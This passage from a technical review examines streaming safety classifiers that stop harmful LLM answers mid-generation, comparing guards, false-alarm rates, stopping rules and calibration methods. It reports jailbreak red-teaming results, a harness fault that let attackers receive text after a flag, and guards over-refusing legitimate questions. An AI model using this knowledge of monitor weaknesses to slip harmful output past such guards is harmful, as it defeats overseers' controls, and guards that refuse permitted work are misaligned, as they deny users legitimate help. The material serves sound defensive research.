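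With the plain token score, this target is also a forecast. For training answers that share an opening, the loss on that opening is smallest when the score equals the proportion of those answers that are harmful. Kavumba and colleagues object that the method marks generic openings such as "The" as unsafe whenever the answer turns out to be harmful. That is true for a single answer, but across many answers the labels average to the mix in the training set. If half of the training answers that begin with "The" are harmful, the score for "The" tends towards 0.5, even though hardly any answers in real use that begin this way are harmful.

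The main results come from two different versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on most forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial service. The improved version refused over 95% of a held-out set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Because the 3,000 hours of testing were spent on the prototype, they don't show how well the improved version resists human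 attackers.

In a sample of prompts from the testing programme, most of the protection came from the input classifier, which acts before the answer begins. With safety training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded against Claude. The input classifier reduced this to 2%. Adding the output classifier, which monitors the answer, removed about three quarters of the remaining successes, bringing the rate to 0.5%.

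### The published successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which, like HaloGuard 2.0, reads the answer together with the request. To reduce the compute this requires, the final system works in two stages. First, a linear probe, a very simple classifier, scores every exchange using the internal activations Claude already computes, which adds almost no compute. If the score is high, a separate exchange classifier built from a small Claude model also scores the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to this second stage.

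How the probe is trained affects whether it detects harm or forecasts it. Cunningham and colleagues consider two answers with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. Training with ordinary cross-entropy pushes the probe's score for that opening to 0.5. This score would be correct as StreamGuard's forecast if half of the likely continuations were harmful, but Cunningham and colleagues consider it a mistake because the opening itself is harmless.

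Their solution is to weight the tokens unequally. Let zₜ be the probe's output before conversion to a probability, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a stop. The loss is

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(zₜ)), with wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where σ converts zₜ into a probability. A token with z = 4, or 98% harmful, weighs about 3,000 times as much as one with z = −4, or 2% harmful. In a harmful answer, the probe can therefore score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, provided that it gives a high score later. In a benign answer, a single confident false alarm dominates the loss. SCM's logic loss rests on a similar idea, since it too asks only for one high score somewhere in a harmful answer.

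The weighting discourages high scores on openings that harmful answers share with benign ones. But if an opening occurs only in harmful answers, nothing in the loss discourages a high score before the harm begins, so the probe may predict harm as well as detect it.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, including their own version of the earlier design. A serious failure here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

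| System | Computing cost | Serious failures | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Its refusal rate comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The researchers compare it with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement didn't come from the new architecture. The evidence on robustness is thin despite the number of attempts, with only one failure in one row and 13 in another. Even the difference between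 the first system and the last could be due to chance or to the different Claude models they guarded.

### What the scores leave out

The 813 answers used to time Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard are all harmful, so precision on them is automatically 100% and F1 depends only on recall. StreamGuard caught 95.1% of the answers, which gives an F1 of 97.5 regardless of how often it would flag benign answers.

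False-alarm rates from different tests aren't directly comparable. SCM-7B stopped 2.3% of benign answers in FineHarm, but more than a third of the dataset's benign answers respond to harmful requests, where mistakes are likely. The 0.05% for the newest Constitutional Classifiers is the share of all traffic refused, including correct refusals, and nearly all of that traffic has nothing to do with weapons. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

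Some success rates don't account for when the guard raises a flag. In tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues had a grader assess the harm in each complete answer. They counted an attempt as blocked if the guard raised a flag at any point, even on the last token of a long set of instructions. They acknowledge that this may make the guard look better than it is.

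SCM stops an answer after 18% of its text on average. This figure measures how much text the user has seen, but not how much of it came after the harmful content began.

Sentences in FineHarm's harmful answers average about 20 words, and 46% of them are harmful. If the harmful sentences were placed at random, the first would begin after about 23 words on average, so a stop after 75 words would leak roughly 50. If they were clustered, the first would come later and less text would leak. On the 300 answers in *NExT-Guard*, SCM tended to stop before the harmful content began, which would mean little or no leaked text in those cases. The same guard can therefore stop late on one dataset and early on another, and we can't tell which from the stop position alone.

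An answer may continue even after a guard flags it at the right moment. During the tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. That is about 96 words, more than SCM would show users of an average harmful answer.

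## Which legitimate answers are interrupted by mistake?

Guards often stop answers about overdoses, computer security or chemistry that a nurse, an engineer or a student has good reason to want, but they rarely stop answers about everyday subjects such as cooking. Lenin and colleagues sorted the false alarms of their guard, HaloGuard 2.0, into three kinds and found that each kind needs different training data to correct.

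### Three kinds of false alarm

A boundary false alarm stops an answer that is allowed but close to the policy's limit. A security engineer who wants to patch a flaw needs an explanation that uses much the same words as an attacker's instructions. The two differ in how much usable detail they give, but the opening of an answer may show only its topic. *FreoStream* gives the example of a guard that stops at "overdose" in "how to overdose", even when the text is about preventing overdoses.

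A lexical false alarm comes from an alarming word used innocently. HaloGuard's examples include "crack" as the name of a pastry, "coke" as a drink, "shoot" in photography and "kill the lights".

In a prompt-driven false alarm, the guard flags a safe answer because of the request. The guard needs the request as context, but it can come to rely on the request so heavily that it flags the answer at or near the first token, regardless of what follows. Lenin and colleagues found that training on more harmless answers about sensitive topics doesn't fix this. The guard needs training on both safe and unsafe answers to the same request.

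The timing of a flag helps to identify this kind of false alarm. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens, when an answer might contain only "Sure, here". At the first token, the score was 0.59 for safe answers that the guard later flagged and 0.24 for other safe answers. One token gives very little information about an answer, so nearly all of that gap must come from the request.

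Guards that wait for the whole answer can make a mistake very similar to the prompt-driven false alarms that Lenin and colleagues describe as specific to streaming. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven automated safety judges on answers in Chinese. One, PolyGuard, flagged between 98.66% and 99.95% of the safe answers to three well-known role-play jailbreaks. It also caught most harmful answers to those jailbreaks, as any guard that flags nearly everything would.

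### The matched-pair test

Lenin and colleagues wrote a test to find out how much their guard relied on the request. The test has 332 requests with two answers each, one that is safe throughout and one that starts harmlessly but turns harmful midway. The guard gets a pair right only if it stops the harmful answer and lets the safe one finish.

They ran the test on the base guard, the version trained only on their first corpus. Nearly all unsafe answers in that corpus are harmful from the first token. The pair counts below are calculated from the percentages.

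| What the base guard stopped | Share of pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful answer | 13.9% | 46 |
| Both answers | 45.8% | 152 |
| Neither answer | 40.4% | 134 |
| Only the safe answer | 0% | 0 |

In 86% of pairs, the guard gave both answers the same verdict even though only one was harmful. A guard that judged only the request would always do this, stopping both answers if the request sounded dangerous and neither if it didn't. The timing of the flags also suggests that the guard relied little on the harmful content itself. On the harmful answers, the median first flag came 40 tokens (about 30 words) before that content began, so the guard was usually reacting to something else.

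Lenin and colleagues also cite the last row of the table, arguing that a guard that read the answers would get at least some pairs backwards. This argument is weaker, because a perfect guard would never get a pair backwards either. The two answers in a pair also share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so a guard that reacted to single words might stop both. The scores at the first token are better evidence because they come before the answer contains any words likely to trigger the guard, although they come from a different version of the guard.

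The base guard took some account of the answers. HarmBench, a public benchmark, contains 400 answers to harmful requests, and half of the answers are unsafe. The base guard flagged 84.5% of the unsafe answers and none of the safe ones, which would be impossible if it had looked only at the requests. The safe answers are presumably mostly refusals, which are easy to tell from answers that comply. The shortcut of judging by the request seems to cause false alarms mostly when a safe answer engages with a sensitive question, which is the kind of answer a legitimate user wants.

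### Training the guard on pairs

Lenin and colleagues first tried a simpler remedy. They relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe and trained the guard on them, without adding harmful answers to match. The false-alarm rate halved, but the share of harmful answers caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard had learned to treat whole topics as safe.

Lenin and colleagues then generated pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request in similar words and at similar length, but only one gives usable help with something harmful. In an early version, different language models wrote the safe and harmful answers. Training on these pairs raised the guard's score on the matched-pair test from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The researchers suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognise which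 model wrote each answer, so in later versions they used a single model to write both.

The 332 test pairs came from the same pipeline that produced the corrective training data, so a guard trained on that data can score well by learning patterns specific to that pipeline. The base guard wasn't trained on that data, so this weakness affects later improvements on the test more than the original finding of 13.9%.

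The final corrective corpus has 106,043 answers, about half of them unsafe. Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the base guard on it, but the copy did worse than the original on the benchmarks. In an earlier round of the work, the copy had an average F1 of 69.1, against 72.8 for the base guard. It made fewer prompt-driven and lexical mistakes, but its scores had bunched together, so no single threshold separated harmful from benign answers as well as before.

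Their solution was to average the two guards:

θ_released = ½ · θ_base + ½ · θ_corrective

Here θ stands for all of a guard's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter of the released guard is the mean of the two corresponding values. This averaging keeps most of the correction and restores the spread of the scores.

| Benchmark | False alarms, base guard | False alarms, released guard | Misses, base guard | Misses, released guard |
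|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| XSTest-Response | 14.1% | 5.4% | 14.1% | 6.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 14.1% | 4.9% | 28.7% | 30.1% |
| SafeRLHF | 28.5% | 17.7% | 31.2% | 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 26.0% | 18.3% | 32.5% | 19.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.7% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 7.9% |
| All six | 23.0% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.5% |

Across the six benchmarks, false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912 out of roughly 6,360 safe answers. The guard also missed fewer harmful answers, so it didn't simply become more lenient. The false-alarm rate hardly changed on Aegis 2.0. It fell most, in relative terms, on XSTest-Response and WildGuardTest, where most answers are safe replies to requests that sound harmful.

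The released guard still misses about one harmful answer in five, and nearly one in three on WildGuardTest. Its gains may also be smaller on unfamiliar data, because Lenin and colleagues chose what to put in the corrective corpus by studying the guard's mistakes on their own development data and on these same six benchmarks. They kept copies and near-copies of the benchmark answers out of training, but the new answers still target the kinds of mistakes the guard made on the benchmarks.

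Some of the remaining errors may not be mistakes by the guard. The team reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors by an intermediate version of the guard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% to differences in policy. Some errors were counted under more than one cause.

In an earlier round, the equal average had a higher average F1 than the corrective guard alone (81.0 against 76.3), but it had lost much of the ability that the pairs were meant to teach. Its onset recall, the team's measure of how well a guard detects harm that starts midway, was 47.6%, against 72.6% for the corrective guard. Lenin and colleagues suggest that services that care most about catching harm early may prefer a mix closer to the corrective guard. They give no matched-pair score for the released guard, so it is unclear how often it still judges an answer by the request.

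### Differences between subjects

Specialists get more false alarms than other users. Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's improved Constitutional Classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku to block information about chemical weapons, on two sets of chemistry questions. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and 26.05% on PhD-level questions from GPQA. These rates combine the input and output classifiers, so some of the blocks would have come before the answer began.

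Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers may lack the expertise to judge advanced chemistry. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets at the same level of protection against jailbreaks, which supports this explanation. The training data may also have contributed, because the chemistry that the constitution lists as permitted is mostly everyday, industrial or school chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and high-school lab work.

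Exam questions poorly represent what people ask a chatbot, so the researchers also tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Claude refused 3.6% of these requests, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. In a general sample of Claude.ai conversations, the same classifiers had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, about a ninth as much.

The number of forbidden subjects also affects the false-positive rate. The rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74% when Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, which cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones.

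### Differences between languages

A multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 covers 17 languages. Lenin and colleagues tested it on PolyGuardPrompts, which contains the same 1,709 conversations in every language, so subject matter can't explain differences in the results between languages.

| Language | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% |
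| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% |

Each language has about 1,425 safe answers and 284 harmful ones. The guard interrupted about 180 safe answers in Hindi, compared with 67 in English, and missed about 63 harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 13 in English. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. The guard makes more of both errors in Hindi and Thai, so it is worse at telling safe from harmful text in those languages.

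The cause is unclear. The underlying language model may be weaker in Hindi and Thai, or translation may have changed the meaning of some test answers so that their labels no longer fit. Rates in daily use could also differ from the test rates for the many Hindi speakers who mix Hindi with English, because every conversation in the guard's training data is in a single language.

### Why benchmark rates don't carry over to ordinary traffic

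A guard's false-alarm rate depends on which benign answers it is tested on. In the *FreoStream* tests, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model had an over-refusal rate of 49.9% on one set of sensitive but harmless requests and 14.6% on another, although GPT-4o wrote the answers in both. Researchers deliberately choose difficult cases, because guards make so few mistakes on everyday answers such as recipes that measuring them would require a very large sample.

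The rate for a whole service is a weighted average over the kinds of benign answers it produces:

false-alarm rate = Σₖ (share of benign answers of kind k) · (false-alarm rate for kind k)

Suppose a guard wrongly stops 14% of sensitive benign answers and 0.1% of other benign answers. On a chatbot where 1% of benign answers are sensitive, it wrongly stops 0.24% of benign answers overall. On a medical service where 60% are sensitive, it wrongly stops 8.4%.

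There is no standard way to convert a guard's rate of mistaken blocks on difficult prompts into its rate on ordinary ones, because the gap between the two varies from guard to guard. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares text guards on deliberately difficult benign prompts and on ordinary ones. Its figures imply that one guard blocked the difficult prompts 65 percentage points more often than the ordinary ones, while another guard's gap was only nine points. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with defences against fraud and impersonation, recommends estimating the rate from the service's own benign traffic, or at least adjusting it to match that traffic.

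Benchmarks are also misleading about what share of stops are mistakes. Almost half of the answers in HaloGuard 2.0's six benchmarks are unsafe, and 84% of the answers the guard flags there are harmful. Suppose that only one answer in 1,000 is harmful on the chatbot with the 0.24% false-alarm rate, and that the guard catches 80% of harmful answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it would correctly stop 80 and wrongly stop about 240, so three quarters of stops would be mistakes.

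A larger share of alerts are false when the benign cases are difficult. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a related problem, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. With attacks making up 2% of cases, 11.7% of one detector's alerts were correct when all the other cases were ordinary, compared with 3.9% when they were all difficult.

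### What live services report

The most precise production figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who report a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, for their newest Constitutional Classifiers. They measured it in a shadow deployment, where a system typically scores real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but it includes correct refusals, so it is best read as an upper limit on false alarms. A guard whose policy covered more than weapons would have more opportunities to make mistakes.

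Anthropic's experience was quite different after it released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model with much broader safeguards, in June 2026. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That percentage isn't comparable with the earlier one, since a session can contain many queries and the Fable 5 safeguards also cover other subjects, such as hacking. *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that in July users posted screenshots of flagged questions about caterpillars, mitochondria and open problems in cancer research.

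Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic and didn't want to delay the release. As a safety margin, the classifier blocked content that was very likely benign. In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier retrained on more detailed rules about what to allow, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. That figure covers both correct and mistaken blocks, so we can't calculate from it how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

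False positives seem to be more common in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology, attempts to copy the model, and the development of advanced language models as the three restricted areas with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It warns users to expect frequent blocks in the fourth area, offensive cybersecurity, but gives no rates for any of the four. The classifiers also check stored memories, files and web search results that the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

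Some of these blocks happen before the first token and others midway through an answer. Only a block midway through can leave the user with a partial answer. Anthropic charges differently for the two, so it presumably records the type of each block, but none of its published block rates separate them.

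## How does the threshold trade missed harm against interrupted answers?

With a lower threshold, a service catches more harmful answers but interrupts more legitimate ones. The stopping rule can also require several high scores instead of one, which affects how often it stops answers and how early it can stop them.

### Four stopping rules

Let pₜ be the guard's score at token t and τ the threshold. The simplest rule stops the answer at the first token for which

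pₜ ≥ τ

Li and colleagues designed a more tolerant rule for their guard, SCM. They call it delay-k, and it stops the answer at the first token for which

(number of tokens i ≤ t with pᵢ ≥ τ) ≥ k

The flagged tokens can be anywhere in the answer so far. With k = 1, this is the simplest rule again.

For a guard with one numerical score, Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule of two flags in a row means

min(pₜ₋₁, pₜ) ≥ τ

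The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls this debouncing, an engineering term for ignoring a switch's brief flickers between on and off. Kavumba and colleagues used the same rule when testing StreamGuard on answers.

HaloGuard 2.0 has a two-part rule. It stops an answer as soon as

pₜ ≥ 0.975 or min(pₜ₋₁, pₜ) ≥ 0.70

According to Lenin and colleagues, the first part is for short answers that comply at once, such as "Sure. Step 1: ...", and the second is for answers that drift gradually, with scores that stay fairly high but never peak sharply.

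The invented scores for the bleach answer show how much the choice of rule can matter. They reach 0.72 at "ammonia", stay at or above 0.70 through "for a stronger", peak at 0.86 on "clean", and fall once the warning begins.

| Rule | Where it stops the bleach answer |
|---|---|
| One score of 0.85 | "clean", token 10 |
| Four scores of 0.70 (delay-4) | "stronger", token 9 |
| Two scores in a row of 0.85 | Never |
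| HaloGuard's two-part rule | "for", token 7 |

Scores from real guards are scaled differently, so a 0.70 from one guard may indicate as much risk as a 0.95 from another. The table therefore compares only the rules.

Lenin and colleagues chose HaloGuard's two thresholds by trying combinations in steps of 0.025 on the same six benchmarks they used to report its accuracy. To measure how much this inflated the scores, they also chose thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half. The average F1 fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. Using a separate threshold for each benchmark would have added about three points, but they rejected this because there is no way to tell which benchmark a request to a live service resembles.

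A separate threshold is recommended for each guard. The English version of HaloGuard misses harmful answers at a higher rate than it interrupts safe ones, but the multilingual version wrongly flagged 1,482 safe answers and missed 360 harmful ones on its test set. Part of that imbalance arises because only 16.6% of the answers in the test set are harmful.

### Waiting for more flags

Li and colleagues tested delay-k with k from 1 to 10. Precision for harmful answers rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

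The held-out part of FineHarm has roughly 1,280 harmful and 1,620 benign answers. With that mix, the percentages correspond to these approximate counts:

| k | Harmful answers missed | Benign answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 (1%) | 240 (15%) |
| 10 | 115 (9%) | 24 (1.5%) |

Raising the threshold k to 10 lets over 200 more benign answers finish, but also about 100 more harmful ones. Li and colleagues leave the choice of k to the service, but suggest a small k for filtering children's content and a larger one for customer service, where frequent interruptions would annoy users.

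A larger k also delays the stop. With k = 10, the model produces at least ten flagged tokens before the answer is stopped, and if the guard was right, most of them are leaked harmful text.

Delay-k is also more likely to wrongly stop long answers, because its flag count never resets. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 1% of benign tokens, independently, and stops the answer at the tenth flag. A benign answer of 300 tokens gets three flags on average and reaches ten only about once in 1,000 times. At 2,000 tokens, the average is 20 flags, and the guard stops more than 99% of benign answers. A rule that requires the flags to be close together is less likely to make this error.

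### Why long runs miss short answers

A rule can't stop a nine-token answer if it needs ten flagged tokens, ten high scores in a row, or an average over ten tokens. Such a short answer can still do harm, for instance a "Yes" to someone who asks whether a dangerous dose is safe.

Lenin and colleagues required every candidate rule for the English HaloGuard to be able to stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. The single-score part of their rule can fire on the first token, and the two-in-a-row part on the second. But their multilingual guard stops an answer only after three scores in a row of at least 0.675, so it always misses harmful answers of one or two tokens.

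This flaw has little effect on benchmark scores. If one harmful test answer in 200 is shorter than three tokens, missing all of them lowers recall by at most half a percentage point. Fewer false alarms on long answers may raise F1 by more than these misses lower it, so a researcher who picks the rule with the best F1 could easily pick one that never catches a short answer.

### False alarms accumulate with length

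If a guard wrongly flags each benign token with probability q, independently of the others, and one flag is enough to stop, the probability that it interrupts an answer of n tokens is

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a guard has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly flagging each token, and its errors are independent, it would interrupt about 1% of legitimate 1,000-token answers and 4.9% of 5,000-token answers. It would therefore interrupt long technical explanations far more often than short replies.

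A low false-alarm rate per token can still mean a high rate per answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies detectors that try to spot the token at which a model starts making things up. The answers in the study average about 120 tokens. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of tokens, independently, would interrupt 70% of these answers. Keeping false alarms to 1% of answers would require a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per token.

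*Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) measured the effect of length on a detector that scores a video piece by piece and raises an alarm if any piece looks AI-generated. In the paper's main dataset, the real clips were longer than the generated ones, so they had more chances to cause a false alarm. The probability that a generated clip outscored a real one fell from 0.80 after the first piece to 0.64 over full clips. When the researchers matched the clips for length, the probability stayed at 0.68 throughout.

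However, each token's score is usually close to the previous one, because a single token changes the text very little. In Itkin's data, neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94, and it took about 22 tokens for the scores to become roughly independent. By that measure, the detector has only five or six independent chances to make an error in a 120-token answer.

The error rate per token is a poor guide to the number of interrupted answers, because wrong flags can be spread across many answers or concentrated in one. Suppose a guard wrongly flags ten tokens in 1,000 benign answers of 1,000 tokens each, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 tokens. The guard interrupts 1% of the answers if the flags fall in ten different answers, but only 0.1% if they all fall in the same one.

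The service can avoid the problem by setting the threshold from each answer's highest score. Under the simplest rule, an answer sets off the guard if and only if its highest score reaches the threshold. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that a threshold set on the highest scores of complete benign samples therefore limits false alarms, no matter when in the answer they occur. Setting a separate threshold for each length, each allowing a 1% error rate, does not limit them in this way, because a benign sample can cross an early threshold and still stay below the final one.

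For the delay-k rule, the equivalent number is the k-th highest score in the answer. For the two-in-a-row rule, it is the highest value of min(pₜ₋₁, pₜ). Under each rule, the service needs only one number per complete answer, regardless of the answer's length or how strongly its scores are correlated.

### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, turn this idea into a procedure for setting the threshold. They use conformal risk control, a method introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The service first collects n complete answers that it knows to be safe, runs the guard over them and records the highest score in each. R(τ) is the share of these calibration answers that would set off the guard at threshold τ. The service then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

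n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false-alarm rate it is willing to accept. (Schirmer and colleagues write the rule for safety scores, with an alarm when the score falls too low. This is the same rule for harm scores.)

If *a* of the *n* safe answers trigger the guard, (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 1) must be no greater than the target. With 999 safe answers and a target of 1%, (*a* + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01, so at most nine answers may trigger the guard.

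The extra 1 accounts for the next answer. If a new safe answer comes from the same source as the 999, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. The threshold lies just above the tenth-highest calibration score, so the new answer triggers the guard only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%.

The calculation works for any guard, but a poor guard reaches a 1% false-alarm rate only at a threshold so high that it misses most harmful answers. With fewer than 99 safe answers in the sample, the only way to meet a 1% target is to never stop an answer. A 0.1% target takes at least 999 safe answers, none of which may trigger the guard.

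The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the service might have drawn. With nine triggers out of 999, there is about a 46% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 1%, though usually only slightly. For more certainty, a service can use a stricter version, which meets the target for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives a binomial formula for this. For 999 answers, a 1% target and 95% confidence, the formula allows four triggers instead of nine.

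The service can instead use the procedure to limit misses, by calibrating on harmful answers and picking the highest threshold that misses few enough of them. Schirmer and colleagues found that this worked on mathematical errors, but a low miss rate came with a high false-alarm rate. One threshold can meet a target for false alarms or for misses, but it can meet both only if the guard separates harmful answers from legitimate ones well enough. They also count misses without regard to when the alarm comes, so a low miss rate doesn't guarantee that little harmful text leaks before the alarm.

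### Sequential tests

A threshold applied to each score separately ignores earlier scores. Thirty moderately high scores in a row may be better evidence of harm than one very high score. Sequential tests add up the evidence from successive scores as the model generates the answer.

Sadhuka and colleagues use an e-process, a running measure of evidence, to monitor AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps. A separate model, the verifier, scores each step, and the test tries to predict whether the task will fail. Applied to harmful answers, their measure would be

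Eₜ = P(p₁ … pₜ | harmful answer) / P(p₁ … pₜ | benign answer)

If Eₜ is 20, the scores so far are 20 times as likely for a harmful answer as for a benign one. The test stops the answer when Eₜ reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. For a 1% rate, Eₜ has to reach 100.

The reasoning can be understood as a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the answer is not benign. If it is benign, the odds are fair, so the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 100 is at most 1%. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the gambler checks the balance. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) uses the same principle to detect when software following an object through a video has lost it.

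Nobody knows the two probabilities in Eₜ, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio. For every step t, they train a small classifier that takes the scores so far and outputs a probability of failure. In terms of harm, with that probability as r and the share of harmful answers in the calibration data as π,

Eₜ ≈ r/(1 − r) · (1 − π)/π

If 10% of the calibration answers are harmful and r is 0.90, Eₜ is 9 × 9 = 81, which is too low to stop the answer at α = 1%. If r is 0.92, Eₜ is about 104, which is high enough to stop it.

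Because this ratio is only an estimate, Ville's inequality no longer strictly applies. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold on the highest value of Eₜ in each successful calibration run, much as conformal risk control does with the highest score. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, they compared four methods with a deliberately loose false-alarm target of 40%:

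| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own probabilities, uncalibrated | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated e-process, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's scores, calibrated on the most suspicious step | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated e-process, calibrated on its highest value | 31% | 78% |

The e-process with a calibrated threshold caught far more failures than the calibrated scores while staying within the false-alarm target. Part of its lead may come from coarse scores. For the tool-using agents in the study, the verifier was a language model that wrote its probability as text. If many runs tie at the same round number, the threshold for the calibrated scores has to exclude all of them, which would explain a false-alarm rate of 12% when 40% was allowed.

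Sadhuka and colleagues also tested verifier scores that they had adjusted to match observed success rates, so that 70% of runs with a score of 0.7 succeed. These scores also failed to keep false alarms within the target. They help predict what share of stops will be mistakes, but the target limits the share of good runs that the monitor stops.

Schirmer and colleagues compared the e-process with their simpler thresholds and found that no method was best overall. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. On FineHarm, with scores from SCM, the simple thresholds caught the most harmful answers, close to all of them. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers, the calibrated e-process caught the most, but every method stayed below 80%. The scores there came from Llama Guard, which wasn't trained to check unfinished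 text.

All methods kept to their false-alarm targets, except that the e-process with the 1/α threshold exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on mathematical solutions by a small Mistral model. The study's targets ranged from 5% to 50%. Even a 5% rate means interrupting one legitimate answer in 20, so the results don't show which method is best at the much lower rates that a live service needs.

Sadhuka and colleagues report that their e-process ends failing runs earlier than a calibrated threshold does, while Schirmer and colleagues found that simple thresholds raise the alarm earlier. The studies used different verifiers and may also have measured different things. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the sequences that a method catches, so a method that also catches difficult cases late gets a worse average than one that misses them.

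For a service that streams text, the threshold set by conformal risk control has a practical advantage over the e-process in these studies. It needs one number per answer, while the e-process needs a classifier for every step and enough calibration data at every length.

### When the traffic changes

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) states that the guarantee requires the losses to be monotone and exchangeable. Monotonicity is easy to meet, because lowering a single threshold can only add false alarms. Exchangeability requires, roughly, that the calibration answers and the new answers come from the same mix, which may easily not hold in a live service.

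Suppose 10% of a service's benign answers are about sensitive subjects, and the guard interrupts 9% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall interruption rate is 0.99%, which meets a 1% target. If students ask more about toxicology before exams and the sensitive share doubles to 20%, the overall rate rises to about 1.9%, although neither the guard nor the threshold has changed. Even before the shift, the service met the target only on average, because people with sensitive questions were already losing 9% of their answers.

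Cakiroglu and colleagues measured such a drift. With a target of 5%, their video detector raised false alarms on 3.9% of real clips from the same source as the calibration clips, and on 6.8% of those from another dataset. Separate thresholds for each length did about as well on the first dataset, but raised 1.7 to 2.8 times as many false alarms as the single threshold once the data changed.

A new version of the language model can also invalidate the calibration, for example by writing longer answers, which give the guard more chances to make a mistake. Guarantees about misses are even less reliable, because attackers look for requests that the guard handles badly. Their future attempts won't resemble a calibration set collected before they knew how the guard behaves.

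A service can recalibrate the threshold on recent traffic, but it needs complete answers to do so. If the live guard cut an answer off, nobody knows what its highest score would have been or whether the full answer would have been legitimate. The service has to let the model finish some of these answers without showing them to the user, or test the new threshold in a shadow deployment.

### One million answers

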